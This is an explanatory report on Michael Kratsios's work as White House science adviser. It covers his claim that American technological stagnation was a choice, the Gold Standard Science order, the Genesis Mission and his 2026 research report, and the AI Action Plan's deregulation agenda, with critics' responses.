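# Michael Kratsios on American leadership in AI: his speeches and doctrine as White House science adviser

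## Kratsios's office and his claim that American stagnation was a choice

Michael Kratsios is an American political adviser and former technology executive. He is President Donald Trump's science adviser and, since March 2025, has directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates science and technology policy across federal agencies. In his speeches he has argued fairly consistently that American technology slowed down because the country let it, that federal research needs stricter standards, that AI developers need fewer domestic rules, and that no international body should govern AI. He took up research standards in a speech at the National Academy of Sciences in May 2025, and the administration turned his case for fewer rules into policy in its AI Action Plan that July. His claim about the slowdown came before both, and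 much of the rest of his doctrine depends on it, because a government that caused the stagnation can presumably also end it.

### What the director of OSTP can decide

Congress created OSTP in 1976. By law, the office advises the president and leads work across agencies on science and technology policies and budgets. Its director also leads the National Science and Technology Council, through which the agencies coordinate their research. OSTP has about 150 employees, runs no laboratories, and is not a grant-making agency. Congress sets the budgets of the agencies that fund research, and the Commerce Department administers the export controls that matter most for AI chips.

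The director's tools are guidance to agencies and access to the president. Guidance can matter a lot. In 2014 OSTP halted federal funding for gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous), and in 2022 it told agencies to make the research they fund free to read as soon as it is published. Kratsios has used the office to publish plans. He released a report on federal research in July 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *White House OSTP Report Offers Recommendations to Revitalize R&D Enterprise*). A month later OSTP issued a national security strategy for science and technology, with undersea, space and AI as its battlefield priorities (Smith, 2026, *OSTP Issues National Security Science, Tech Strategy*).

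The influence of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) depends on the president. During Trump's first term, its staff fell from 135 to 45 by November 2017, and the director's post was vacant for about two years. Kratsios studied politics at Princeton and was chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel before joining the White House in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer. For a while he was OSTP's only political appointee and ran it in practice. The Senate confirmed him as US chief technology officer in 2019, and in July 2020 he also became the Pentagon's acting research chief. In that job, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography *Michael Kratsios*, he managed the largest research and development budget of any single organization in the world. Between Trump's terms he was a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

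The Senate confirmed Kratsios as OSTP director on March 25, 2025, by 74 votes to 25. He was the first nominee for the post without a doctorate, and some experts objected to his lack of a scientific background.

### Trump's letter

The day after the vote, Trump (2025) set the new director three tasks in *Letter to Michael Kratsios*. Kratsios was to work out how the United States could stay ahead of its rivals in critical technologies such as AI, quantum information science and nuclear technology; how it could revitalize its research enterprise; and how it could ensure that scientific progress raises growth and improves the lives of all Americans.

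Trump modeled his letter to Kratsios on one that President Franklin Roosevelt sent in November 1944 to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office. Roosevelt asked what science could do for the country in peacetime. Bush answered in 1945 with the report *Science, the Endless Frontier*. He argued for large public funding of basic research, and the report helped bring about the National Science Foundation. Trump tells Kratsios that he is tasking him "just as FDR tasked Vannevar Bush".

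Trump's questions are less open because he supplies much of the answer to each. Under the first, he calls for dismantling regulatory barriers, spurring private investment and advancing American companies abroad. Under the second, he wants new ways of funding research and less administrative "box checking". Kratsios still had to explain why these were the right remedies, and he made his first attempt within three weeks.

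### The Endless Frontiers speech

Kratsios gave the speech on April 14, 2025, at the Endless Frontiers Retreat, a technology and policy event in Austin, Texas, whose name recalls Bush's report. The White House published it as *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (Kratsios, 2025). He argues that American technology advanced faster in the middle of the twentieth century than it does now, that Americans brought the slowdown on themselves, mainly through regulation, and that they can therefore choose to end it.

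Kratsios pointed to the years just before the 1976 bicentennial as a time when the United States moved faster. By the end of 1972 the country had 30 nuclear plants in operation, 55 under construction, and more than 80 others planned or on order. Apollo 17 put the eleventh and twelfth men on the Moon that year. In 1967 the X-15 rocket plane had reached Mach 6.7, still the speed record for a crewed aircraft.

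As evidence of the slowdown, he described what came after each of these. Over the past 30 years, he said, the country had built three commercial reactors and closed ten. Nobody has walked on the Moon since Apollo 17. Concorde is out of service, passenger planes fly slower than they used to, and American trains "crawl" compared with foreign ones. He added that Americans spend almost twice as much on health care as people in peer nations but have the lowest life expectancy among them. He acknowledged large language models, ambitions for reusable spacecraft, and satellite networks, but considered them small compared with the leaps of the last century.

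Kratsios explained the causes of stagnation in only a few sentences. "Stagnation was a choice," he said, and the well-intentioned regulation of the 1970s became "an ever-tightening ratchet" that made it harder and harder to build. He also blamed lowered ambitions, bureaucracy, a reliance on immigration and cheap foreign labor in place of better machines, and a habit of borrowing from the future. The phrase that made the headlines, "spirit of fear", was not part of this explanation for fifty years of slow progress. He used it elsewhere in the speech to describe the Biden administration, which he accused of protecting its own managerial power from disruption. His much-mocked remark that American technologies let us "manipulate time and space" was figurative. The next sentence, about annihilating distance and raising productivity, makes clear that he meant things like fast transport and better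 tools.

### Did regulation cause the slowdown?

The regulatory explanation has some support. The main federal environmental laws date from around 1970, and American productivity growth slowed a few years later. In 2020 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that environmental impact statements took four and a half years on average. Nuclear power is probably Kratsios's best case, because changing safety rules forced utilities to redesign plants they were already building. But the utilities had also ordered those plants expecting electricity demand to keep growing by about 7 percent a year. Demand grew more slowly after the oil shock of 1973, and many cancellations followed.

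His other examples fit less well. The X-15 made its last flight in 1968, before the regulatory regime he blames. The Moon landings ended because President Nixon and Congress stopped paying for them; NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4 percent in the mid-1960s to about 1 percent a decade later. Concorde was a British and French aircraft that burned a great deal of fuel to carry about a hundred passengers, though an American ban on supersonic flight over land did limit its routes. Fast trains run in France and Japan, and neither country is known for light regulation. Life expectancy depends heavily on overdoses, obesity and access to care, which are not obviously caused by slow technological progress.

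Some economists attribute the slowdown to causes that nobody chose. Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), argues that electricity, the combustion engine and indoor plumbing transformed daily life in a way that can happen only once. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The chip result is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's claim, because chip design is one of the less regulated parts of the economy. Productivity growth also fell across most of the rich world in the 1970s, under many different regulatory systems. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, since several of those countries passed environmental laws in the same years.

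The timing of immigration and productivity growth weakens the point about cheap labor. The foreign-born share of the population was below 5 percent in 1970, about the lowest on record, so immigration was low when the slowdown began. The share was much higher in the late 1990s, when productivity growth picked up for several years.

In October 2026 Kratsios told the economist Tyler Cowen, in a *New York Times* interview, that science is slowing and that the private sector should take a bigger part in it. *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (Donovan, 2026) calls the evidence for a slowdown relatively weak, but accepts it for the sake of argument and points out that business was funding a growing share of research at the time. Private money now makes up three-quarters of American spending on research and development, and companies fund a third of basic research,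 up from 19 percent in 2000. This does not show that private funding caused a slowdown, and it has little bearing on the complaint about building rules, but it does make more private money an odd remedy. Donovan also notes that federal research spending peaked in the late 1960s, in the Apollo and atomic years, and went overwhelmingly to development, meaning the building of machines.

Those are the years that Kratsios holds up as the standard. Trump's letter relies on the same history, since its three triumphs are the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the internet, and the federal government paid for the first two outright and for the beginnings of the third. Calling the stagnation a choice is still fairly defensible. Policy did shape several of the outcomes on Kratsios's list, but in some of the most striking cases the choice was to spend less public money, and repealing rules would not reverse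 it. Kratsios gave no estimate of how much of the slowdown came from regulation, though his case for deregulation depends on it. If the share is large, deregulation could restore much of the lost speed, but if the reason is that new ideas now take more research to find, deregulation would bring a limited gain and research budgets would matter more.

The administration was cutting those budgets as he spoke. Mathews (2025), in *Trump's tech and science policy chief*, reported from the retreat that the Education Department had frozen $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard University less than an hour before the speech. NASA had already closed its chief scientist's office. On stage, Kratsios praised universities for their early-stage research and complained that a National Science Foundation grant can take a year to obtain. He did not mention the cuts, and nobody asked him about them.

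### Promoting and protecting American technology

Kratsios based a two-part program of "promotion" and "protection" on this diagnosis. He presented it as a correction to the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" policy of tight controls on a small number of sensitive technologies, because he believed that guarding a lead does nothing to extend it.

Promotion starts with research funding, where Kratsios wants more prizes, faster grants and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product before anyone has made it. He also wants officials to review rules and ask "whom they really protect and what they really cost". Finally, he wants the government to buy American technology early for its own use and help companies sell it abroad, an idea that later grew into the administration's AI export program.

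Protection is aimed mainly at China. It covers intellectual property theft and research security, including closer oversight of foreign collaborators. It also means keeping Chinese suppliers out of American and allied infrastructure and supply chains, and using export controls, which are legal limits on selling certain goods or know-how to certain countries or buyers. Kratsios asked for "strict and simple" controls, along with rules requiring sellers to know who their customers are. He said that peace with China depends on keeping it from obtaining the most advanced American technology.

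The two halves conflict when a product is worth both selling and withholding, such as AI chips. Kratsios's answer is to sell the technology to allies but not to China. Trump has been more flexible. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China in return for a 25 percent cut for the US government. OSTP's director can argue against such a sale but cannot stop it.

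### Who else runs AI policy in the White House

Kratsios has always shared responsibility for AI policy. Trump began his second term with the venture capitalist David Sacks as "AI and crypto czar", an informal title for an official who coordinates a subject across the government. Sacks worked closely with Kratsios but did not report to him, as Mathews noted in a correction. Early in 2026 Sacks left the role for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of mostly outside advisers that he and Kratsios co-chair, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

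His departure did not obviously strengthen Kratsios. *Inside the White House's AI power center*, published by Axios in June 2026, listed the people then in charge. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic, in effect a licensing regime for its models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had become the contact for worried companies and was feuding with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, over the response. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was carrying on Sacks's work, including the push to override state AI laws. The article does not mention Kratsios. This is only one article, but Lutnick's rise fits what OSTP's powers would suggest, that in a crisis influence goes to an official who can sign a binding order.

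On September 29 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Five days later he made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, head of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal effort on AI. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton shares the leadership with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel director and Emil Michael, who now holds the Pentagon research post that Kratsios once filled. Bessent and Vice President JD Vance are also members (Carter, *Trump announces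 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The early reports do not name Kratsios as a member, but they did not give a complete list.

The Force is formally weaker than OSTP. It has no statutory authority and no budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), whereas Congress wrote OSTP's duties into law. But Clayton can also draw on his intelligence job, and in November he became interim head of the White House cyber office (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Kratsios was still OSTP director that month. He keeps the office's legal duties, its work on federal research and his seat at the head of the advisory council, but Clayton now has the job of coordinating AI policy across the government.

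## Gold standard science and the reform of federal research

Kratsios set out his plans for federal research on May 19, 2025, in a speech at the National Academy of Sciences, a society of leading researchers that also advises the government. He said that American science was producing less for the money spent on it, that career pressures and political fashion had weakened its standards, and that it needed to return to "Gold Standard Science", his term for principles that good scientists already profess. Four days later, Trump used the phrase in the title of an executive order.

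### The case he made to the Academy

Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the National Academy of Sciences*, began with evidence that scientific progress has slowed. He said that papers and patents have become less disruptive since 1980, and that biomedical budgets have soared since the 1990s while new drug approvals "have flatlined or even declined".

The usual measure of disruption counts a paper as disruptive when later papers cite it without citing the older work it drew on. In 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk reported a steep fall in that measure. Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that much of the fall came from flawed data, because papers with no recorded references automatically got the highest score. The claim about drugs is weaker. The Food and Drug Administration approved 50 new drugs in 2024, compared with about 30 a year in the 1990s. Each new drug does take far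 more research than it used to, which is a better argument, and Kratsios has since used it.

He then gave two cases of failed standards. The first was a celebrated 2009 paper on Alzheimer's disease. Other researchers had shown by 2012 that its result did not hold up, but it went on to collect more than 800 citations, and *Nature* did not retract it until December 2023. The case is a good example of how slowly science can correct itself, but the work came from the drug company Genentech, so rules for federal research would not have caught it.

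The second case was the closing of schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. Kratsios said the best evidence showed that children were at low risk and did not spread the virus much, and that experts closed ranks instead of listening to colleagues in other fields. It was clear fairly early that children were at low risk, but in the spring of 2020 it was less certain how much schools contributed to the spread. The state and local officials who closed schools also had to weigh more than the science.

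He also blamed diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, which he called an "existential threat" to diversity of thought. He said that NASA had until recently required research proposals to include plans for "inclusion goals", and that half of each panel judging them had to be DEI professionals.

About two weeks before the speech, the White House had asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) by more than half and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, by about 40 percent. Kratsios did not mention the request, but he defended spending less. He said that industry now spends more than three times as much on research and development as the federal government, which lets agencies concentrate on basic research and the national interest. He argued that spending more on the wrong things "is far worse than spending less money on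 the right ...". That is a sensible argument for choosing projects well, but it supports a large cut only if agencies can tell in advance which projects are the wrong ones, which is hardest in basic research.

### What the order requires

Trump signed the order, the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, on May 23, 2025. It lists nine tenets but does not define them. In ordinary scientific usage they mean roughly the following:

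- *Reproducible*: other researchers can get the same result.
- *Transparent*: the authors show their data and methods.
- *Communicative of error and uncertainty*: they admit mistakes and state how sure they are.
- *Collaborative and interdisciplinary*: they draw on expertise outside their own field.
- *Skeptical of its findings and assumptions*: they try to break their own conclusions.
- *Structured for falsifiability of hypotheses*: the evidence could prove the hypothesis wrong.
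- *Subject to unbiased peer review*: independent experts check the work.
- *Accepting of negative results as positive outcomes*: an experiment that finds no effect still counts as knowledge.
- *Without conflicts of interest*: nobody involved gains from a particular answer.

The order also directs agencies to publish the data and models behind their influential findings, and to avoid highly unlikely worst-case scenarios unless they are legally required or relevant to the decision. Trump's examples of bad practice include a very high-emissions climate scenario and a pessimistic projection of the right whale population that threatened the Maine lobster fishery.

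Kratsios issued guidance on gold standard science on June 23. Most of it describes the tenets and each agency's duties under them (Seger, *OSTP Issues Guidance for Executive Order on Restoring Gold Standard Science*, 2025). Agencies then had 60 days to report publicly on what they were doing (White House, *OSTP Issues Agency Guidance for Gold Standard Science*, 2025).

In their plans, agencies at first mostly promised to continue or expand existing policies, according to Daniel (2025) in *‘Gold Standard Science’ Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts*. NSF wrote that scientists would need "cultural change" before they treated null results as worthwhile. NIH was considering a larger step. It would stop approving the scientific content of its staff's papers and check them only for compliance with policy and regulations. Maryam Zaringhalam of the Center for Open Science, who worked at OSTP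 under Biden, took the plans as a sign that agencies had been pursuing these goals all along and that there was little to "restore".

The order's opening claim, that public confidence in scientists has fallen significantly in five years, also needs some qualification. *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), by FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, cites Pew polling that shows trust below its pre-pandemic level but starting to recover. Pew found that 87 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, 73 percent in October 2023 and 76 percent a year later.

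### Who should judge compliance

Few scientists object to the tenets themselves. Seven experts on research integrity, including the editor in chief of *Nature* and the psychologist Brian Nosek, who has led large replication projects, commented on the guidance in their own names. In *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science*, Lupia, Goodman and colleagues (2025) welcomed its emphasis on skepticism and open communication but had reservations about how agencies would apply it. They wanted agencies to leave room for work that starts from observation, as many discoveries do, before anyone has a hypothesis to falsify. They also warned of "double standards and not gold standards" if critics of a finding did not have to meet the same standards as its authors.

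Enforcement is much more contentious. Each agency head chooses a "senior appointee" to run the process for handling alleged violations. This must be a presidential appointee, someone acting in such a post, or a non-career member of the senior civil service. Scientific information can be corrected through this process, and the appointee can refer employees for discipline. The appointee may, but need not, consult scientists when setting it up, and in most cases complaints have no other route. In 2021 Biden had asked agencies to give the job of protecting scientific integrity to a senior career employee where possible, and Trump's order revokes those designations.

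These rules apply to agency employees and, where practicable, contractors. In August 2025 Trump signed another order that affects university scientists more directly. Under it, political appointees review discretionary grants, and peer reviewers' recommendations are only advisory.

The scientists object that an appointee could use the language of good practice to suppress a finding the administration dislikes. In *Trump's Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics*, Barbati-Dajches (2025), an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the order a "smoke screen" for a political agenda. Barbati-Dajches later told Daniel that agencies wrote integrity policies mainly to keep political influence out of science, and that OSTP's guidance did not emphasize this. As an example of the standards slipping, Zaringhalam cited a report concluding that greenhouse gases do less damage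 than most scientists believe, which the Energy Department commissioned and did not put through regular peer review. An appointee chosen by the energy secretary would oversee any complaint about that report.

Under the order, agencies' new integrity policies should allow for dissenting views and protect employees from efforts to block alternative scientific opinions. But 484 NIH employees wrote to their director in June 2025 that the administration was applying academic freedom selectively, and cited interrupted grants on health disparities and COVID as censorship. *Tentative agreement on how science should be supported?* (Clancy, 2026) quotes the editor Ari Schulman on two contradictory stories in Trump's science policy, one about restoring trust and freeing scientists from paperwork and the other about a "crackdown" on DEI and elite universities. Scientists who have lived through the crackdown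 have some reason to distrust the promised reforms.

Kratsios replied in a June 2025 op-ed that "those appointed to represent the people" have a responsibility to help direct taxpayer-funded research. He developed the point a year later in a long report to Trump, *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios 2026). He argued that only the parts of the research system that answer to voters can choose among competing priorities, and that scientists should be free to design and carry out the work.

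This is a good answer to anyone who thinks scientists alone should decide how to divide public money between, say, fusion and cancer, but a poor one to the objection about enforcement. Whether a study is reproducible depends on how researchers carried it out, which Kratsios's own division of labor leaves to scientists. Appointees could keep control of priorities while career scientists judged compliance, without contradicting his argument.

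### A study that nobody can repeat

Who decides matters more because the tenets are hard to apply. In 1951 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill wrote to every doctor in Britain to ask about smoking. They and their successors followed more than 34,000 of the male doctors for 50 years and found that lifelong smokers died about ten years younger than those who had never smoked. It is not obvious whether that study counts as reproducible.

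The answer depends on what the word means. A 2019 National Academies report uses "reproducibility" for getting the same numbers from the same data and analysis. Anyone with access to the doctors' records could do this, but medical records are private, and Trump's order exempts sensitive personal information from its disclosure rules. The report uses "replicability" for collecting new data and reaching the same conclusion. Strictly replicating this study would take another 50 years, in a population with different habits and better medicine. Researchers could not run an experiment instead, because assigning people to smoke would be unethical.

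Scientists accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer because many kinds of study pointed the same way. Lupia and colleagues use this case to argue that agencies should apply the nine tenets mainly to such converging findings and less to single studies. They write that the individual smoking studies might not satisfy all nine tenets, but that the studies together do. The order allows this approach because agencies must weigh the whole body of evidence, with replicability as only one of several factors.

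But the text would not clearly stop an official from setting aside an inconvenient long-term study by calling it irreproducible. There is a precedent from Trump's first term. In January 2021 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule that gave less weight to studies whose underlying data were not public, which would have counted against air pollution research that relies on private health records. A federal judge threw the rule out within a month.

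### Gold standard science and the Genesis Mission

In his 2026 report, Kratsios gives a newer reason to care about reproducibility. AI systems learn from the scientific literature, which he describes as "riddled with error". Between half and two-thirds of psychology studies failed to replicate when retested, as did more than a third of well-known economics experiments. AI could make this worse by producing plausible results faster than anyone can check them. Submissions to one leading AI conference rose by about 60 percent in a single year.

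Kratsios also wants to use AI to check published research. Software agents would read a paper, rebuild its computing environment, rerun the analysis and compare the output with the published claims. This could make it easier to test whether the same data and code produce the same results. Testing whether a laboratory result holds with new cells or new patients would still require new experiments. NIH has started an initiative to support replication studies.

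Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the government's main program for AI in science, on November 24, 2025. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the energy secretary to build a platform that links federal supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. Kratsios provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them.

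The Department of Energy (2025) said the mission would double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The order does not contain that goal, but it calls for annual reports on scientific advances, publications and prototypes. Kratsios warns that AI makes papers trivial to generate, so a count of publications would be a bad measure of success.

The order provided no funding. In July 2026 Kratsios announced that eight more agencies and departments, including NSF, NASA and the Pentagon, were joining the mission. In *Statement before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*, Kratsios (2026) put the total commitments at more than $5 billion. He did not say how much of that was new or over how many years the agencies would spend it. Even if they spent it all in one year, it would be about 2.5 percent of the roughly $200 billion the federal government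 spends annually on research and development.

### The July 2026 report

Kratsios published *Science: A New Golden Age* on July 21, 2026, in response to the letter in which Trump compared him to Vannevar Bush. He accepts Bush's case that government must fund research that markets will not, but thinks the institutions built on it no longer work well. Much of his evidence concerns young scientists. Some grants take up to 20 months to arrive, and the government has added at least 270 requirements to research grants since 1991. The average age of NIH's lead investigators rose from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008.

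He mainly recommends funding people more and institutions less. He wants more fellowships that scientists can take with them when they move, and more grants of five years or longer for the best researchers. "Fast grants" would require an application of only a few pages and be decided in under a month. With a "golden ticket", a single reviewer could back an unusual proposal that a committee would reject. He also wants to fund teams of ten to a hundred people for projects too big for a university laboratory but not profitable enough for a company. NSF's new X-Labs program is an early attempt at this. Finally, he wants agencies to run controlled experiments on their funding methods, which is part of a field known as metascience.

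Decent evidence supports some of this. One study that Kratsios cites found that scientists with long-term support and tolerance for early failure produced more hits and more misses. Another found that when a star biomedical researcher died unexpectedly, outsiders entered the field and often wrote highly cited papers. Golden tickets are more speculative, and he asks agencies only to study and test them.

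An annexed memo, which Kratsios signed with the budget director, Russell Vought, sets the deadlines. Every agency with at least $3 billion in research funding for 2026 had 90 days, until October 19, to submit a plan with specific actions, timelines and responsible offices. These plans cover how agencies use their existing funds. Changes in funding levels go into the agencies' budget requests for fiscal year 2028, and Kratsios and Vought asked agencies to use those requests to shift funding toward basic research and the physical sciences.

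Some scientists saw the report as a way to steer public money to companies. Jeremy Berg, a former director of an NIH institute, told *The New York Times* that "they're trying to turn it into a venture capital model", a remark Eos repeated. *OSTP Vision for Science is a 'Golden Age' for Corporations* (Donovan, 2026) makes a similar charge in its title. The memo only partly supports this view. It directs agencies to justify any large expansion of late-stage development by showing that the work would not happen without federal support. But it also favors projects that attract outside money and calls for prizes that draw in three private dollars for each federal one, which would tend to help research with a visible commercial use.

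### The budget

The day after the report came out, Kratsios told the House science committee that the administration wanted to fundamentally reshape how the government conducts and funds research, with AI as the cornerstone, according to GovCIO's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science*. In his written statement, which did not mention budget cuts, he called his recommendations "bipartisan and nonpartisan" and asked Congress to put them into law.

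Congress largely rejected the cuts that the White House sought for 2026, and the argument over the next budget continues. AIP's policy news service reported that Senate appropriators, unlike the House, have proposed modest increases for NSF and for NASA's science programs ahead of a December 11 deadline.

Donovan acknowledges that the administration has proposed the largest research and development budget in history, but adds that most of the money would go to the Pentagon's development and testing programs. The budget can therefore be both a record and a cut, depending on whether one counts weapons development. The proposed spending also fits badly with the memo, in which Kratsios asks agencies to move money from development toward basic research.

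### Is science slowing down?

Kratsios made his case to a wider audience in his interview with Tyler Cowen in October 2026. Besides the claims about a slowdown and the role of private money, he made three others, according to Donovan's summary. He said that the current system assumes that the government funds basic university research and companies then commercialize it, that scientists must adapt to AI to stay relevant, and that the amount the government spends on science calls for more public accountability.

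Donovan mainly replies that the first claim describes a system that never existed. In the government's own laboratories, 74 percent of research spending goes to development and less than 10 percent to basic research. Other federal research has always served public needs, such as accurate maps and working fire hydrants, without aiming at a product. Kratsios's report partly concedes this by calling the university-to-industry model a simplification even in Bush's day. Donovan is more persuasive about the research companies neglect. They pay for basic research that serves their business, as in AI and quantum computing, but are less likely to pursue work like the study of venom from the Gila monster lizard, which unexpectedly led to new obesity drugs.

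There is better evidence that scientific output per researcher has fallen than that total output has. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, points out that American productivity growth is lower than in the 1950s and 1960s, although the country does much more research. Ritter contrasts OSTP, which appears to blame the slowdown on problems at funding agencies and universities, with the many economists who think discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates.

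Kratsios considers the economists' view and answers that fields have often looked exhausted just before a breakthrough, as physics did when a professor told the young Max Planck that little remained to discover. This shows that a slow field can revive, but not that bad institutions made it slow.

His own figures suggest that they are only part of the explanation. He cites a finding that researchers spend nearly half of their federally funded research time on paperwork. Abolishing all the paperwork would almost double their time for science, a large gain, but one that could happen only once. He also cites the study of computer chips by Bloom and colleagues, but most chip researchers work for companies that never apply for a federal grant. Industry also does most of the research on new drugs, where the number of drugs per billion dollars spent has fallen about eightyfold since 1950, though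 the decline had largely stopped by about 2010.

Which explanation is right matters for the budget, because better grants could make up for a modest cut only if institutions are the main problem. Kratsios wants agencies to run experiments that could settle part of this by showing how much more scientists discover with longer grants and fewer forms.

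## Deregulation and the AI Action Plan

Kratsios blames regulation for much of America's technological slowdown, and he wants to keep it from slowing AI too. The administration's AI Action Plan, released on July 23, 2025, tells federal agencies to remove rules that hold AI back and to speed up construction of data centers and power plants. The administration has since tried to stop states from writing their own AI rules. In 2026 it also began asking developers for early access to their most capable models, which is harder to reconcile with his case for deregulation.

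### How the administration wrote the plan

Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Three days later he gave Kratsios, David Sacks and the national security adviser 180 days to produce a plan. Kratsios described the work a week after the plan's release in an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, published as *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). He said officials had debated whether to write another AI strategy at all and decided they wanted a list of actions. OSTP asked the public for ideas and got about 10,000 responses, from AI companies, banks, civil society groups and Hollywood stars.

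CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* lists Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also acting national security adviser, as the plan's authors. According to Statecraft (2025), a newsletter about how government works, the lead author was Dean Ball, then on Kratsios's staff. Kratsios shared the formal credit, but his office also ran the consultation and now coordinates agencies' work on the plan.

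The innovation pillar is mostly about regulation. According to Construction Dive, it directs OSTP to ask the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and the White House budget office to coordinate an effort to revise or repeal them. It says agencies that award AI-related funding should consider a state's AI regulations before giving it money. It also supports open models, which anyone can download and modify, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under relaxed rules.

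One part of the plan adds a rule requiring AI models bought by the government to be "truth-seeking" and free of ideological bias. Trump signed an order imposing it on the day the plan was released. Kratsios told senators that federal contracts gave the government "a lot of leverage" over developers. Senator Ed Markey called this extortion and asked whether the rule would disqualify Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which had posted that its maker tried to make it appeal to the right. Kratsios said the restrictions would apply to any model that failed the standard, which officials had not yet defined.

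The infrastructure pillar covers permits, the electric grid, chip factories and training for skilled trades. Kratsios wants more "categorical exclusions", which exempt classes of projects from detailed environmental review, and he told CSIS that he would judge progress by the time from a developer's first application to the start of construction. The government can also offer its own land, and by October 2025 the Energy Department had picked four sites for data centers. But he told Statecraft that many of the delays come from state and local governments, which he can only try to persuade. Some delays have nothing to do with permits. The head of a company building a huge data center in Texas told him the company was flying in electricians from more than 40 states.

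### The argument for deregulation

Kratsios argues that existing law already covers most uses of AI. A lender that discriminates breaks the law whether a person or a model turned the applicant down. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) made the same argument to OSTP, adding that new compliance costs burden small firms most. EPIC, a privacy group, makes the best objection, that such laws are hard to enforce when neither the regulator nor the developer can explain how a system reached its decision. Kratsios partly concedes this. He told senators that the science of evaluating AI models is "certainly not advanced enough", and made it his top priority for NIST, the government's standards agency.

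He also says that older rules block AI because the people who wrote them assumed a human operator. His favorite example is drones. In Trump's first term, the government let companies test flights that the rules normally forbade, and he says data from those trials made possible a new rule on flying drones beyond the operator's sight. When he told senators this in September 2025, regulators had only proposed the rule. EPIC replies that laws written before AI are a reason to add protections. Kratsios's two claims are in some tension, since he relies on old laws to protect the public and also wants to loosen some of them. They are compatible only if agencies can remove the obsolete parts of a rule and keep the protection.

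Kratsios wants each regulator to handle AI in its own field, with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covering medical diagnostics and the Transportation Department covering self-driving cars. He contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, a single law that applies across the economy. The contrast is smaller than he suggests, because many of the European law's strictest duties also apply only to particular uses, such as hiring and credit. He said that American regulators know enough about AI and will get better at it. Four months earlier, the health department had announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. A harder problem is that the most capable models are general-purpose. The same model can help a doctor read a scan and help a criminal break into the hospital's computers, and no sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself.

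The last step links domestic rules to foreign competition. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards," according to the White House's *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. Europe is a counterexample, because it has few leading AI developers, yet several American companies have agreed to follow its code of practice for general-purpose models. Kratsios says this is because Europe is a big market and has American companies "over the barrel of a gun". If so, a region with enough customers can set standards without building the technology. A weaker version of his claim still holds, because countries that depend on American AI would probably give American standards more weight.

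### Asking the public which rules to change

OSTP put the argument into practice on September 26, 2025, with a request for information in the Federal Register (2025). It accepts that the benefits of AI will not come from "complete de-regulation" and describes five kinds of barrier:

- *Mismatch*: a rule assumes human supervision, but the agency could waive it or apply it flexibly.
- *Structural incompatibility*: the law requires a human decision-maker, so only Congress or a full rewrite could fix it.
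- *Lack of clarity*: a law may cover AI, but nobody has explained how.
- *Direct hindrance*: a rule targets AI itself, such as guidance that keeps federal workers from using it on their computers.
- *Organizational factors*: an agency could be flexible but lacks the staff or awareness.

In the six questions, OSTP asked people to cite the exact rule, describe what it prevented, and suggest waivers, clarifications or changes in the law. It received 793 comments.

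The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to OSTP’s Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows which rules business wanted changed, including federal safety standards that require manual controls even in self-driving cars. A brake pedal protects nobody if there is no driver to press it. The vehicle safety agency had announced weeks before the request that it would revise several of these standards, so any change cannot be attributed to the request.

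The Chamber also objected to a rule that makes lenders give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Lenders cannot easily get such reasons from complex models, so the Chamber proposed a "safe harbor" for lenders that use such models under internal controls. But the rule itself protects applicants, because an applicant who does not know why a bank refused her cannot correct an error in her file or tell whether the bank discriminated.

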